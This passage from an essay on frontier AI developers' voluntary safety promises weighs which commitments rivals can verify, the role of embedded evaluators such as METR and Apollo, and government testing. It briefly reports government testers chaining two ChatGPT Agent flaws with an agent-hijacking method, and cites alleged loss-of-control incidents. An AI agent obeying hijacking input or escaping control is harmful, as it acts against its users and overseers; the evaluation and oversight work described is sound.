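Amodei believes that setting an example also influences rivals. thezvi quotes him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. thezvi finds this plausible but objects that Anthropic also sets an example by racing towards superintelligence, and that rivals copy this too.

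### Who would notice a broken promise?

| Promise | What the developer's conduct depends on | Who can check this | What breaking the promise costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pledge | Tests of its own models | Mostly Anthropic | Trust |
| Anthropic's promises about competitors | Rivals' capabilities and safeguards | Nobody fully, since each company knows mainly its own | Trust, though the board can change the terms |
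| OpenAI's clause on adjusting requirements | A rival's release and its safeguards | Anyone can see the release, but few can judge the safeguards | Trust, if anyone finds out that OpenAI adjusted without saying so |
| Anthropic's training delay | Its own view of its security and alignment | Anthropic, and perhaps METR | Trust, and legal trouble if it misleads investors |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing that rivals do | The evaluators | Public complaints from evaluators |

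Qi argues that voluntary promises can hold if rivals can observe them and detect any breach. By that test, the promise to admit evaluators is the strongest of the five, because the evaluators would notice a breach and are free to talk about it. They could also make other promises more believable. For example, METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to confirm when pretraining started, without revealing anything about the model.

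None of these promises carries a fixed penalty. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control. But the suit is over what he sees as the company's safety failures, so it makes accidents more expensive but doesn't penalize broken promises themselves. Expecting to pay for accidents gives a developer more reason to keep the promises that prevent them, but not its other promises.

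### What developers actually share

Evaluators' time is the clearest example of a shared safety resource. METR has only six people at Anthropic and is running two assessments at OpenAI, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Apollo has only six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of work.

Government institutes also test models from private developers. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the US centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers combined these flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Such testing takes up the testers' time, but it also adds to shared safety knowledge if other developers learn from the results.

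The agreements with METR and Apollo give each developer a specific team for specific work. This makes them more like the separate accounts described in the section on shared pools than a pool that everyone draws on at will, so a developer has little reason to book evaluators early just to keep them from a rival. The danger of such hoarding could return if new laws required every developer to have embedded evaluators before enough people had the skills.

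Developers hold their safety compute separately. OpenAI's 20 percent and the roughly 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimated for its own safety work are each a share of one company's resources, so rivals benefit only if that company publishes what it learns. Developers are even further from capping their combined risk than from pooling compute. Anthropic recommends requiring each frontier developer to argue that its own systems are safe, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on the risk that all of them together may create.

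Even the evaluators aren't fully a common resource, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose which ones get access. Experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and it can't easily switch to other developers because so few companies build frontier models.
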